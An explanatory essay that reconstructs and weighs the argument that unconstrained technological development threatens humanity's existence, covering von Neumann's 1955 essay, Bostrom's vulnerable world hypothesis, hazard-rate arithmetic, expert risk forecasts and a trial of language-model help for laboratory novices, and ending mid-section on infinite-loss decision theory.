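# The argument that unconstrained technological development threatens humanity's existence, and what it justifies

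## The argument and its premises

Since the middle of the twentieth century, technology has given people the means to do damage on a planetary scale. Some scientists and philosophers have argued that unconstrained technological development may end humanity, that no benefit could make up for such a loss, and that people should therefore do everything possible to prevent it. Their argument covers technology in general, including nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence and inventions that nobody has made yet.

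In numbered form the argument runs as follows:

1. Unconstrained technological development has a real chance of causing an existential catastrophe.
2. That loss is infinite, or so large that no ordinary benefit compares with it.
3. A risk of such a loss justifies doing everything possible to reduce it.
4. Only measures that address technology as a whole, and that come in advance, reduce the risk enough.

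Conclusion: societies should treat technological development as a global existential concern.

This wording is a reconstruction. The writers it draws on mostly defended one or two of the premises, and some agreed about the danger but doubted the proposed remedy. That position is consistent because the premises differ in kind. Premise 1 is a forecast, premise 2 a value judgement, premise 3 a rule for making decisions and premise 4 a claim about which policies work. Someone could accept the first three and still reject the conclusion because they think separate rules for reactors, pathogens and software would be enough.

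In premise 1, "unconstrained" has to mean that no restraint covers the whole world or all technology, and that work one state forbids can go ahead in another. If it meant that there were no restraints at all, the premise would be false, because every country regulates some technology. Governments license reactors, test drugs and control weapons exports.

The argument focuses on technology because humans have survived natural hazards for a long time, which suggests that the risk from them is fairly low. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the possible causes, cites an estimate that asteroids, eruptions and other hazards unrelated to human activity have a less than 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any given year. The estimate is based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, and it does not account for the fragility of modern societies. Humans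 have no comparable record of surviving the weapons and organisms they have only recently learned to make.

### Catastrophe, hazard and risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. The second half of this definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) counted as existential any risk whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A collapse from which survivors could never rebuild civilisation would qualify. Extinction alone makes a poor definition, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, because humanity will eventually end whatever anyone does. The brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, so the argument concerns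 only premature loss.

A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity could still recover. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) set the lower bound at the death of 10% of the world's population. They acknowledge that this figure is arbitrary, and other researchers prefer 25%. Very few disasters in recorded history have killed even 10%. The 1918 influenza killed at most about 5.4% of the people then alive, and Covid-19 killed a far smaller share.

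The upper boundary matters more. One group of modellers estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly because smoke would dim the sun and ruin harvests. Another group expects much less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who reports both estimates, thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors much less able to cope with other threats. If he is right, even a war on that scale would be a global catastrophe, and premise 2 would apply to it only because of what might follow.

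A hazard is a thing or process that can do harm, such as an asteroid or an engineered virus. The standard formula for risk in disaster research, which Sundaram and Mani use, multiplies hazard by vulnerability, meaning how poorly people can withstand the harm. In their example, a large asteroid causes a global catastrophe if nobody can deflect it, its dust spreads widely, and the dust shuts down food production. Food reserves would lower that risk without changing the hazard, and they would also help after a nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption.

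In a decision about the future, risk also involves probability, which Bostrom takes to be the best estimate people can make with the knowledge they have. His example is the first atomic explosion. The physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to *Global Challenges*, a 2015 report by researchers at Oxford University, J. Robert Oppenheimer halted the bomb project while others checked the calculation. They concluded that Teller was wrong, but called further work "highly desirable". Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, gives the danger as three in a million after a revised calculation. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the explosion as the first man-made existential risk because the people who had to decide did not know that.

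"A real chance" in premise 1 must have this sense, because nobody can observe the frequency of an event that happens at most once. The drawback is that ignorance alone can then create a risk, so a poorly understood experiment may count as dangerous until somebody works out the physics.

### Expected value and the two versions of the argument

Expected value combines probability and severity in one number. Each possible outcome has a value *v* and a probability *p*, and the expected value of a choice is the sum of the products:

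EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose that a new technology brings a benefit worth 100 units unless it causes a catastrophe, that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and that the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units. Then

EV = 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 99.9 − 1,000 = −900.1

Going without the technology has a value of zero, so by this calculation people should go without it, even though it would turn out well 999 times in 1,000.

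In this finite-loss version of the argument, extinction has a very large but finite negative value. Suppose that people intend to use the technology anyway and that a safety measure would halve the chance of catastrophe. The measure would raise the expected value from −900.1 to −400.05, so it is worth about 500 units, or five times the whole benefit of the technology. A second measure that halved the chance again would be worth about 250 units, so it would not be worth adopting if it required giving up 300 units.

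The example supports doing a great deal, but not everything possible, because at some point the next reduction in risk costs more than the expected loss it removes. A larger loss justifies more effort before that point is reached, and extinction may justify a very large effort, but the point exists as long as the loss is finite. The decision also depends on what else the same money and effort could do, including against other hazards. So if the loss is finite, premise 3 has to become the weaker rule that a risk of such a loss justifies any measure whose expected benefit exceeds its cost.

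The infinite-loss version gives extinction an infinite negative value. Any probability above zero then produces an infinite expected loss, whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and a measure that removed the chance altogether would be worth any finite price. "Everything possible" draws its support from here. (Measures that merely shrink the chance are harder to value, since a smaller chance of an infinite loss is still an infinite expected loss.)

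Writers do not always make clear which version of the argument they hold. *Global Challenges*, as quoted by the news site Common Dreams (2015), claims to have made the first list of global risks with impacts that "for all practical purposes can be ...". A loss that is infinite only for practical purposes is a finite loss too large to be worth calculating, so it supports only the weaker rule.

The usual reasons for rating the loss so high concern the amount of value lost, and they also support a large but finite number. Greaves observes that only humans have developed technologies that greatly raise their numbers and living standards, and only they have any realistic prospect of settling beyond the Earth, so their extinction would plausibly destroy far more expected value than that of another species. Bostrom adds that counting future generations multiplies the harm by a factor that depends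 on how heavily one discounts benefits far in the future.

### Von Neumann's essay of 1955

The mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, gave an early and unusually full account of the problem in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He looked twenty-five years ahead because *Fortune* magazine had commissioned the essay for "The Fabulous Future", a series that, according to The Free Press, asked prominent figures to imagine America in 1980.

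In his explanation, the industrial revolution made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster, and each improvement strengthened the others. Human reaction times and habits fix most time scales, so people used the added speed to do larger things in the same time rather than the same things in less time. As a result, firms, armies and states came to cover more ground. Until the early twentieth century this expansion was a safety factor, because more territory and larger political units were always available to absorb the tensions that new machines created. By 1955 the size of the Earth was beginning to limit the expansion.

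Von Neumann thought the crisis came from technology's relation to geography and political organisation, not from accidents or human errors. The effects of a machine could now reach any point on the globe, which was still divided into separate states. He thought those states would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

Besides nuclear weapons, he gave close attention to climate control, which he expected within a few decades. He noted that carbon dioxide from industry might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter on the polar ice could melt it, for an investment comparable to the one that built the railways. A measure in the Arctic might then change the weather in temperate countries, and a state that knew how to improve its own climate would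 also know how to damage a rival's. From such cases he concluded that the danger comes from useful techniques rather than from some particularly vicious invention, and that the more useful these techniques are, the more they can unsettle the world.

This is why he dismissed banning particular technologies as a "pseudosolution". Useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and even military secrecy keeps a subject apart from open science for only five years or so. A ban would also have to last and hold worldwide, though every state would have a competitive motive to break it. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only in a world that had already settled its international problems. He thought the most important reason was that prohibiting invention goes against the whole outlook of the industrial age, and he could imagine people accepting it only after the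 disasters had happened.

He would have preferred to abolish war, but he did not count on it, because the revulsion against war that followed the First World War had faded within twenty years. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He instead recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and new political forms, which he did not try to design. He thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance, and believed he could name only the qualities required: patience, flexibility and intelligence.

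Von Neumann thus accepted something close to premise 1, though he wrote mostly about instability and war and put no probability on extinction. He did not assign the loss a value, finite or infinite, so the essay contains no counterpart to premise 2. He accepted premise 4 only in part, agreeing that measures against one technology at a time would fail but denying that there was a cure for technology as a whole. His forecasts are a reason for some caution about forecasting of this kind. Energy has not become free and no state controls the climate, although the warming he mentioned in passing has continued. He himself remarked that most first guesses about the effects of technological change are wrong.

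### From the hydrogen bomb to existential risk

A month after von Neumann's essay, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others issued *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). It said that no expert would call a war with hydrogen bombs certain to end the human race, but that none could be sure it would not. It added that a ban on the bombs would not suffice, because both sides would start making them again once war broke out. The philosopher Hans Jonas extended the concern from weapons to modern technology in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, where he argued that the worse forecast should weigh more than the better one. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, turned to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Their products might copy themselves, and might require only knowledge rather than rare materials or large plants,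 so that small groups could do what had once taken a state. Joy called for "relinquishment", the deliberate abandonment of the most dangerous lines of research, and cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. Von Neumann had rejected such selective bans. Bostrom's 2002 paper named existential risk and gave the main reason for acting in advance, which is that trial and error cannot work against an existential catastrophe because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. This is also an objection to von Neumann's reliance on small decisions that correct one another, since a wrong decision can be corrected only if somebody survives it. The astronomer Martin Rees brought the subject to a wide public in *Our Final Century* (2003), and research centres followed at Oxford in 2005 and Cambridge in 2011. Bostrom later proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, the conjecture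 that some level of technology would by default devastate civilisation unless the world first changed how it polices and governs itself.

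## Whether continued invention leads to catastrophe

Premise 1 is that unconstrained technological development has a real chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Bostrom introduced a related claim in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and the rest are shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

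### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

Bostrom's main example of a black ball changes one fact about physics. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. In this scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard, who in reality thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers the method and wants to keep it secret. He cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret.

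Even if the American government believed him and closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would make the same discovery. The authorities could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but some would always remain, and no society could give up metal. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities. In the more hopeful of Bostrom's two endings, the survivors live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity. In the other, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb.

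The story does not show how likely such an invention is. It does show that nobody in 1933 knew how hard it would be to make a bomb, and that the difficulty was not a result of human foresight. Bombs are hard to make because fissile material is hard to make. Energy is not the obstacle, as the scientist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He calculates that one kilotonne of explosive yield is a little over four trillion joules, and that this much electricity would cost something like $50,000 at wholesale prices.

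### What the hypothesis claims

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives this condition three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably detect and stop individuals or small groups, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes what those people are about to do.
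- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve problems that require all states to cooperate, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue money, power or status, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

These features give a fairly precise meaning to "unconstrained" in premise 1.

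Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because people could change how the world polices and governs itself, changes he goes on to discuss.

Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to develop capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition lasts. He regards the two hypotheses as the ends of a range, and someone who accepts premise 1 could hold many positions between them.

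### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a type 1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly use it to devastate civilisation. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bomb of a few kilotonnes, most cities would probably survive. But if they could use that year to make a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 in a population of eight billion, belongs to the residual and cannot be deterred.

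The number of people who would devastate civilisation if they could is not fixed. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule produces a significant share of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, but the suggestion is reasonable. If it is right, the danger depends on politics as well as technology. Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of such people would help much. A new weapon might allow one person to kill a million people, a hundred million or everyone, and nobody knows in advance which. Devastating civilisation could therefore take one attacker or several thousand, and halving the number available would matter only in a narrow range of cases. He guesses that it would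 cut the type 1 risk by 5% or 10%.

In a type 2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, many of them on submarines, so neither side could expect to win by striking first. If somebody had found an easy way to track submarines, and missile launches had been very hard to detect, each government would have had reason to attack simply because it feared that the other would, even if neither had unusual motives.

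Type 2b vulnerabilities come from the combined effect of many small actions. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which the climate responds several times more strongly to carbon dioxide than it actually does, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius rather than three. No single driver or factory owner could cause the disaster, but each would gain a little by contributing to it. Bostrom thinks a gain of less than 1% of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population to contribute.

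Type 0 covers accidents, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and people who have cooperated properly and expect to benefit from it cause a catastrophe. For example, a particle physics experiment could turn ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroy the planet. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports estimates for one collider that range from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 million, and notes that cosmic rays frequently collide at much higher energies without doing any damage. Bostrom is more worried that a reassuring calculation might contain a mistake. The calculation that the first atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere happened to be correct, but in the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatonnes and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not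 contribute to the reaction.

### From devastation to extinction

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. Today, 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, which would leave roughly seven billion alive, the world's population in 2011. He set the threshold this low because he wanted to identify events bad enough to justify drastic changes in policing and government, and these include events far short of extinction. He mentions a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe, the "x-VWH", but the paper is mostly about the version for devastation.

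The hypothesis therefore asserts more than premise 1 about probability, because it says "extremely likely" where the premise needs only a real chance. It asserts less about severity. For catastrophes that begin with devastation, the connection is

P(existential catastrophe) = P(devastation) × P(existential catastrophe, given devastation)

If devastation were certain, but only one devastated civilisation in a hundred failed to recover, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be 1%. Someone who has established the vulnerable world hypothesis still has to estimate the chance that a devastated civilisation would fail to recover, and thought experiments about bombs do not help with that estimate.

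The evidence ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews suggests that the last term is small for known hazards. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could wipe out humanity. Diseases from Europe may have killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas without causing its extinction. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low, although Kemp and colleagues complain that researchers have hardly explored the worst cases. Several disasters in succession would be more dangerous than any one of them, but ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it would be very hard for even a combination to cause extinction.

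He thinks technologies nobody has developed yet may well pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. This is reasonable, since the most destructive technologies are among the most recent, but it means the case for premise 1 rests largely on inventions about which there is no evidence.

### How risk accumulates

A small risk that continues for long enough can become a large one. The hazard rate is the probability of an existential catastrophe in a given period, provided that humanity has survived until then. If the hazard rates in successive centuries are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the probability of surviving *n* centuries is

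S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

This holds even if the centuries are not independent of one another, because each hazard rate is already conditional on survival up to that point.

If the hazard rate stays at 10% a century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance of surviving a hundred is less than 1 in 30,000. If the rate instead starts at 10% and halves every century, the chance of surviving each century is 0.9, then 0.95, then 0.975 and so on. These chances approach 1 so quickly that the chance of surviving every century never falls below about 81%. The rate could also fall more slowly, so that in each century it equals 10% divided by the number of that century.

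| Hazard rate | Survival after 10 centuries | After 100 centuries | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every century | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 74% | 59% | 0% |
| 10%, then 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The long-run chance of survival stays above zero if the hazard rates add up to a finite number and no single century brings certain catastrophe. Otherwise it falls to zero. The rates in the bottom row add up to 20%. In the middle row the total grows without limit, but so slowly that humanity would still have about a 47% chance of lasting a thousand centuries.

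Anyone who says that continued invention will *eventually* destroy humanity is therefore assuming that the hazard rate does not fall fast enough to leave a chance of long-term survival, which continued invention alone does not guarantee. The weaker claim that there is a real chance of catastrophe does not need this assumption. Even in the bottom row, the total risk is about 19%, and more than half of it falls in the first century.

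### Whether invention resembles drawing from an urn

The hazard rate would be constant if people drew balls blindly, at a steady pace, from an urn with a fixed proportion of black ones. Critics object that inventions differ from the balls because some inventions change how dangerous others are. A good enough vaccine, for example, can make a lethal virus manageable. If every dangerous invention had an antidote, and people found the antidotes in time, the hazard rate would fall as knowledge grew.

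Bostrom accepts part of this. In his account, a vulnerability begins when someone makes the dangerous discovery and ends when people can afford to prevent unacceptable damage, so the order in which inventions arrive matters. He also suggests changes to the urn metaphor, in which the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, elastic bands might connect some of them, and many people might be reaching in at once. But he sees no guarantee that a protective technology always exists. There may never be one against nuclear weapons, and if destruction is easier than protection even when both are fully developed, the vulnerability remains.

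Nielsen now thinks that the existence of "recipes for ruin", his term for simple and hugely destructive techniques, depends partly on accidents of history, and not only on the laws of physics and the available technology, as he first thought. For instance, whether a particular microbe starts a pandemic depends on which antibodies existing immune systems can produce. The same invention could therefore be a black ball in one world and a grey ball in another. This is encouraging where people can change the relevant facts, but discouraging where they do not know what those facts are.

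Ćirković goes further. He considers the urn too crude a model of the real world and says that luck is hard to prove. He also finds the phrase "if technological development continues" ambiguous, because development that people direct at the source is still development and might never reach the dangerous capabilities. He wants researchers to map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" of computer games, and find the black balls while they are still in the urn. He compares this to the knowledge of a mechanic, who does not know every part of a car but knows how the groups of parts fit together and which of them tend to fail.

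In at least one case, scientists identified the danger of an invention before anyone had made it. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of all known life. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that they thought such bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

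One objection to a complete map is that the space of possible technologies is too large and complicated. Ćirković replies that experts have often called things impossible that later became routine, and he puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. But his examples show that experts are bad at predicting what people will be able to do, which is also a reason to doubt that they could draw the map. Ernest Rutherford, one of the best-qualified physicists in the world, dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine" the day before Szilard had his idea. A partial map would still lower the hazard rate, since some black balls evidently have a recognisable texture, though it is unknown how many do.

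### What survival so far shows

People have had nuclear weapons since 1945 without destroying themselves, which is some evidence against a high annual risk. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026 would have been about 0.02%, so a rate that high is hard to believe. At 1% a year the chance would have been 44%, and at 0.1% it would have been 92%. The record does little to distinguish these two lower rates, because survival is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. Yet over a century, the total risk would be about 63% at 1% a year and about 10% at 0.1%.

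Another difficulty, which philosophers call observation selection, arises because nobody can look back on their own extinction. Suppose a thousand planets like the Earth each face a high risk of extinction, and a few happen to survive. Historians on those few would find no extinction in their records, and neither would historians on a thousand safe planets. Having survived so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though how much weaker is disputed.

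The difficulty mostly disappears for devastation in Bostrom's sense. An event that killed 15% of the world's population would leave billions of people to record it, and no such event has happened since 1945. Applying the arithmetic above to this record therefore gives a much safer estimate of the risk of devastation than of the risk of extinction. Survivors can also count near misses. Archives and retired officers' testimony have revealed several Cold War incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war, though Bostrom notes that scholars disagree about how close it came and how much luck mattered.

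Another version of the argument is that any simple recipe for ruin would already have come about by chance. People have used it to argue against the possibility of Ice-9, the imaginary form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. Nielsen thinks the argument is reasonable for things that chance could easily have produced. But water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction of the arrangements have occurred in nature over billions of years, and a person who understands water would not search them at random. Dangerous weapons generally come from directed searches.

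He illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, they can ignite the sand. The burning magnesium splits the carbon dioxide and releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the planet. Until then, millions of years without a fire would have seemed excellent evidence of safety. Nielsen does not claim that the Earth is like this. The example shows only that a long safe history under one state of knowledge is a poor guide to safety under another. Likewise, the survival record since 1945 covers the technologies of that period and is weak evidence of how safe the next century's technologies will be.

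### Whether development has to continue

Another objection is that technological development might slow down or stop before it reaches anything devastating. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) discusses this for artificial intelligence, but its model is general. Bottlenecks hold development back, and innovations overcome them. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, development stagnates. If they grow at the same rate, development continues at a steady pace, and if innovations grow faster, it accelerates towards what some writers call a singularity. The paper cites economists who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, so that each advance requires more and more researchers.

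They also warn that believing a technology is inevitable can bring it about. States and companies that expect someone to build it have a strong reason to build it first. If so, part of the hazard comes from these expectations and could fall if people changed their minds.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is conditional on continued development, so a permanent halt would not refute it. A slowdown also has less effect than it might seem. If halving the pace of invention cut the hazard rate from 10% to 5% a century, humanity would have a 60% chance of surviving ten centuries rather than 35%. After twenty centuries it would be down to 36%, having drawn the same number of balls over twice the time. Only a hazard rate that keeps falling, or an end to invention, changes the long-run result, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right. (That delay may help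 in other ways, by allowing time for protection, is a separate matter.)

The uneven pace of technological development is also only a limited reason for reassurance. Countries invent at different rates and many possible technologies never get funded, but in the "easy nukes" case one discovery in one country would be enough for catastrophe. The choices of a few governments could matter much more for a technology that requires a huge and expensive programme.

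Predictions of a slowdown also have a mixed record. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who expects most growth to level off, estimated in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini note that US internet use has reached about 92% and is still rising.

### Estimates of the probability

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. People often repeat this as the chance of extinction, as the headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) does, although the article itself uses Ord's term. Most of the total comes from his judgement that there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe from artificial intelligence whose goals differ from those of humans. Engineered pandemics contribute another one in 30.

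*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as completely objective. He said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude, which, read literally, covers a range from about 5% to about 50%. If the risk per century stayed constant, humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries would be 60% at the 5% figure and 0.1% at the 50% figure. Critics have called his figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling, but that the Russian invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race had increased the risk of nuclear war.

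In a 2008 survey, specialists in global catastrophic risk put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, close to Ord's figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because people who think such risks are high are more likely to specialize in them.

The largest attempt to bring in other forecasters was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Although participants earned money for persuading others, few changed their minds.

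Humanity would have a 54% chance of surviving ten centuries if the risk of extinction stayed at 6% per century, and a 90% chance if it stayed at 1%. The two groups also seem to have disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is to lead to extinction. The experts' extinction figure is about a third of their catastrophe figure, and the superforecasters' is about a ninth, although dividing one median by another gives only a rough comparison.

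Commenters on the announcement questioned the numbers for several reasons. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in a million" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that they expected it to be smaller among people used to thinking about probability. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk. One commenter noted that the superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times more likely than an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, whereas Ord had rated the existential risk from engineered pandemics as more than thirty times that from nuclear war.

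Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Both groups underestimated progress in artificial intelligence, the superforecasters more so than the experts. Superforecasters had put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were nearly equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simple rules such as assuming nothing would change.

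The update did not show which group to trust about extinction, because the institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. More answers will come in 2030, but they will also concern ordinary events, and no forecaster has ever been able to learn from a mistaken prediction about human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh says such estimates are weak because some of the events are extremely rare, some have never happened, and some involve several interacting causes. He thinks it is reasonable to regard Ord's figure as partly guesswork.

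The exact number may not matter for premise 1, since most people would call even a 1% chance of extinction within a lifetime a real chance. The premise is harder to defend if the true figure is a thousand or a million times smaller. The effect of asking for odds is a reason to take that possibility seriously, because people may have no firm sense of probabilities so low.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

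Parts of the argument can be tested directly. A type 1 vulnerability requires a destructive technology to become easy enough for untrained people to use. Many researchers fear that AI models could make this true of biology by explaining procedures and correcting mistakes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models available in mid-2025 had that effect.

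The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, while the other half had only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received training only in safety and the use of language models, and had to work out the procedures and choose the materials themselves.

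The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759). With only nine successes, the trial had little power to detect a difference, and the results were compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a more than twofold increase.

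Other measures slightly favoured the language models. In cell culture, 68.8% of people succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues added an analysis in which they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which held people back in the DNA assembly task.

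The trial is good evidence that, in mid-2025, models' high scores on biology tests did not translate into a large advantage for beginners doing laboratory work. It cannot rule out a moderate advantage, and it did not test trained biologists or later models. The average success rate is also not quite the right measure for a type 1 vulnerability, because even a low rate would mean many successes if thousands of people attempted something similar in order to do harm. About 6% of the beginners completed the central tasks within eight weeks. However, they were given a laboratory and materials and did not have to hide what they were doing, and producing a standard laboratory virus is much easier than producing and releasing one that could kill billions.

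## What an infinite loss does to a decision

The surveys described above put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% to 19%, and the true figure could be far lower. If extinction is treated as an infinite loss, it doesn't matter which figure is right, and premise 3 seems to follow directly from premise 2. But premise 3 depends on judging one risky policy to be better than another, and an infinite loss makes that impossible.

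### What "infinite impact" means

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), the complete text of the *Global Challenges* report quoted earlier, gives the fullest explanation of "infinite impact". Pamlin and Armstrong call an impact infinite if all human life ends, or if civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers, which is nearly the same as an existential catastrophe. They also define an "infinite impact threshold", a smaller disaster that could start a chain of events leading to an infinite impact. The threshold matters for their list because they think none of the twelve risks is likely to have an infinite impact directly, and that some physically cannot.

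They use the word "infinite" as a warning, and write that the category is "not meant to be a mathematical definition" and that nothing in reality can be infinite. Their argument is that the usual tools of risk assessment stop working when humanity is at stake. Putting a price on lives helps a society share out limited resources, but after extinction there would be no economy and nothing to share out. Economists also discount future benefits, partly because money invested now can make later generations better off, and this reasoning fails if there are no later generations.

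Pamlin and Armstrong also give a finite estimate of the loss, for readers who need one. They assume that humanity could last another 50 million years with a population of six billion and an average lifespan of 100 years, which comes to three quadrillion future people. They value each life at $28 million, a figure the American judge Richard Posner had suggested for catastrophic risks. The total is $84 sextillion (8.4 × 10²²), though they print $86 sextillion. They warn that the real figure might be orders of magnitude higher.

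Their definition of success also fits a finite loss better than an infinite one. They say people should speak of real progress only when the probability of an infinite impact is "acceptably low, very close to zero", or when the maximum impact is much smaller. If the loss were literally infinite, no probability above zero could be acceptably low.

### The arithmetic

Let *p* be the probability of extinction under some policy, and *v* the finite value of everything that happens otherwise. If extinction has a value of minus infinity, then

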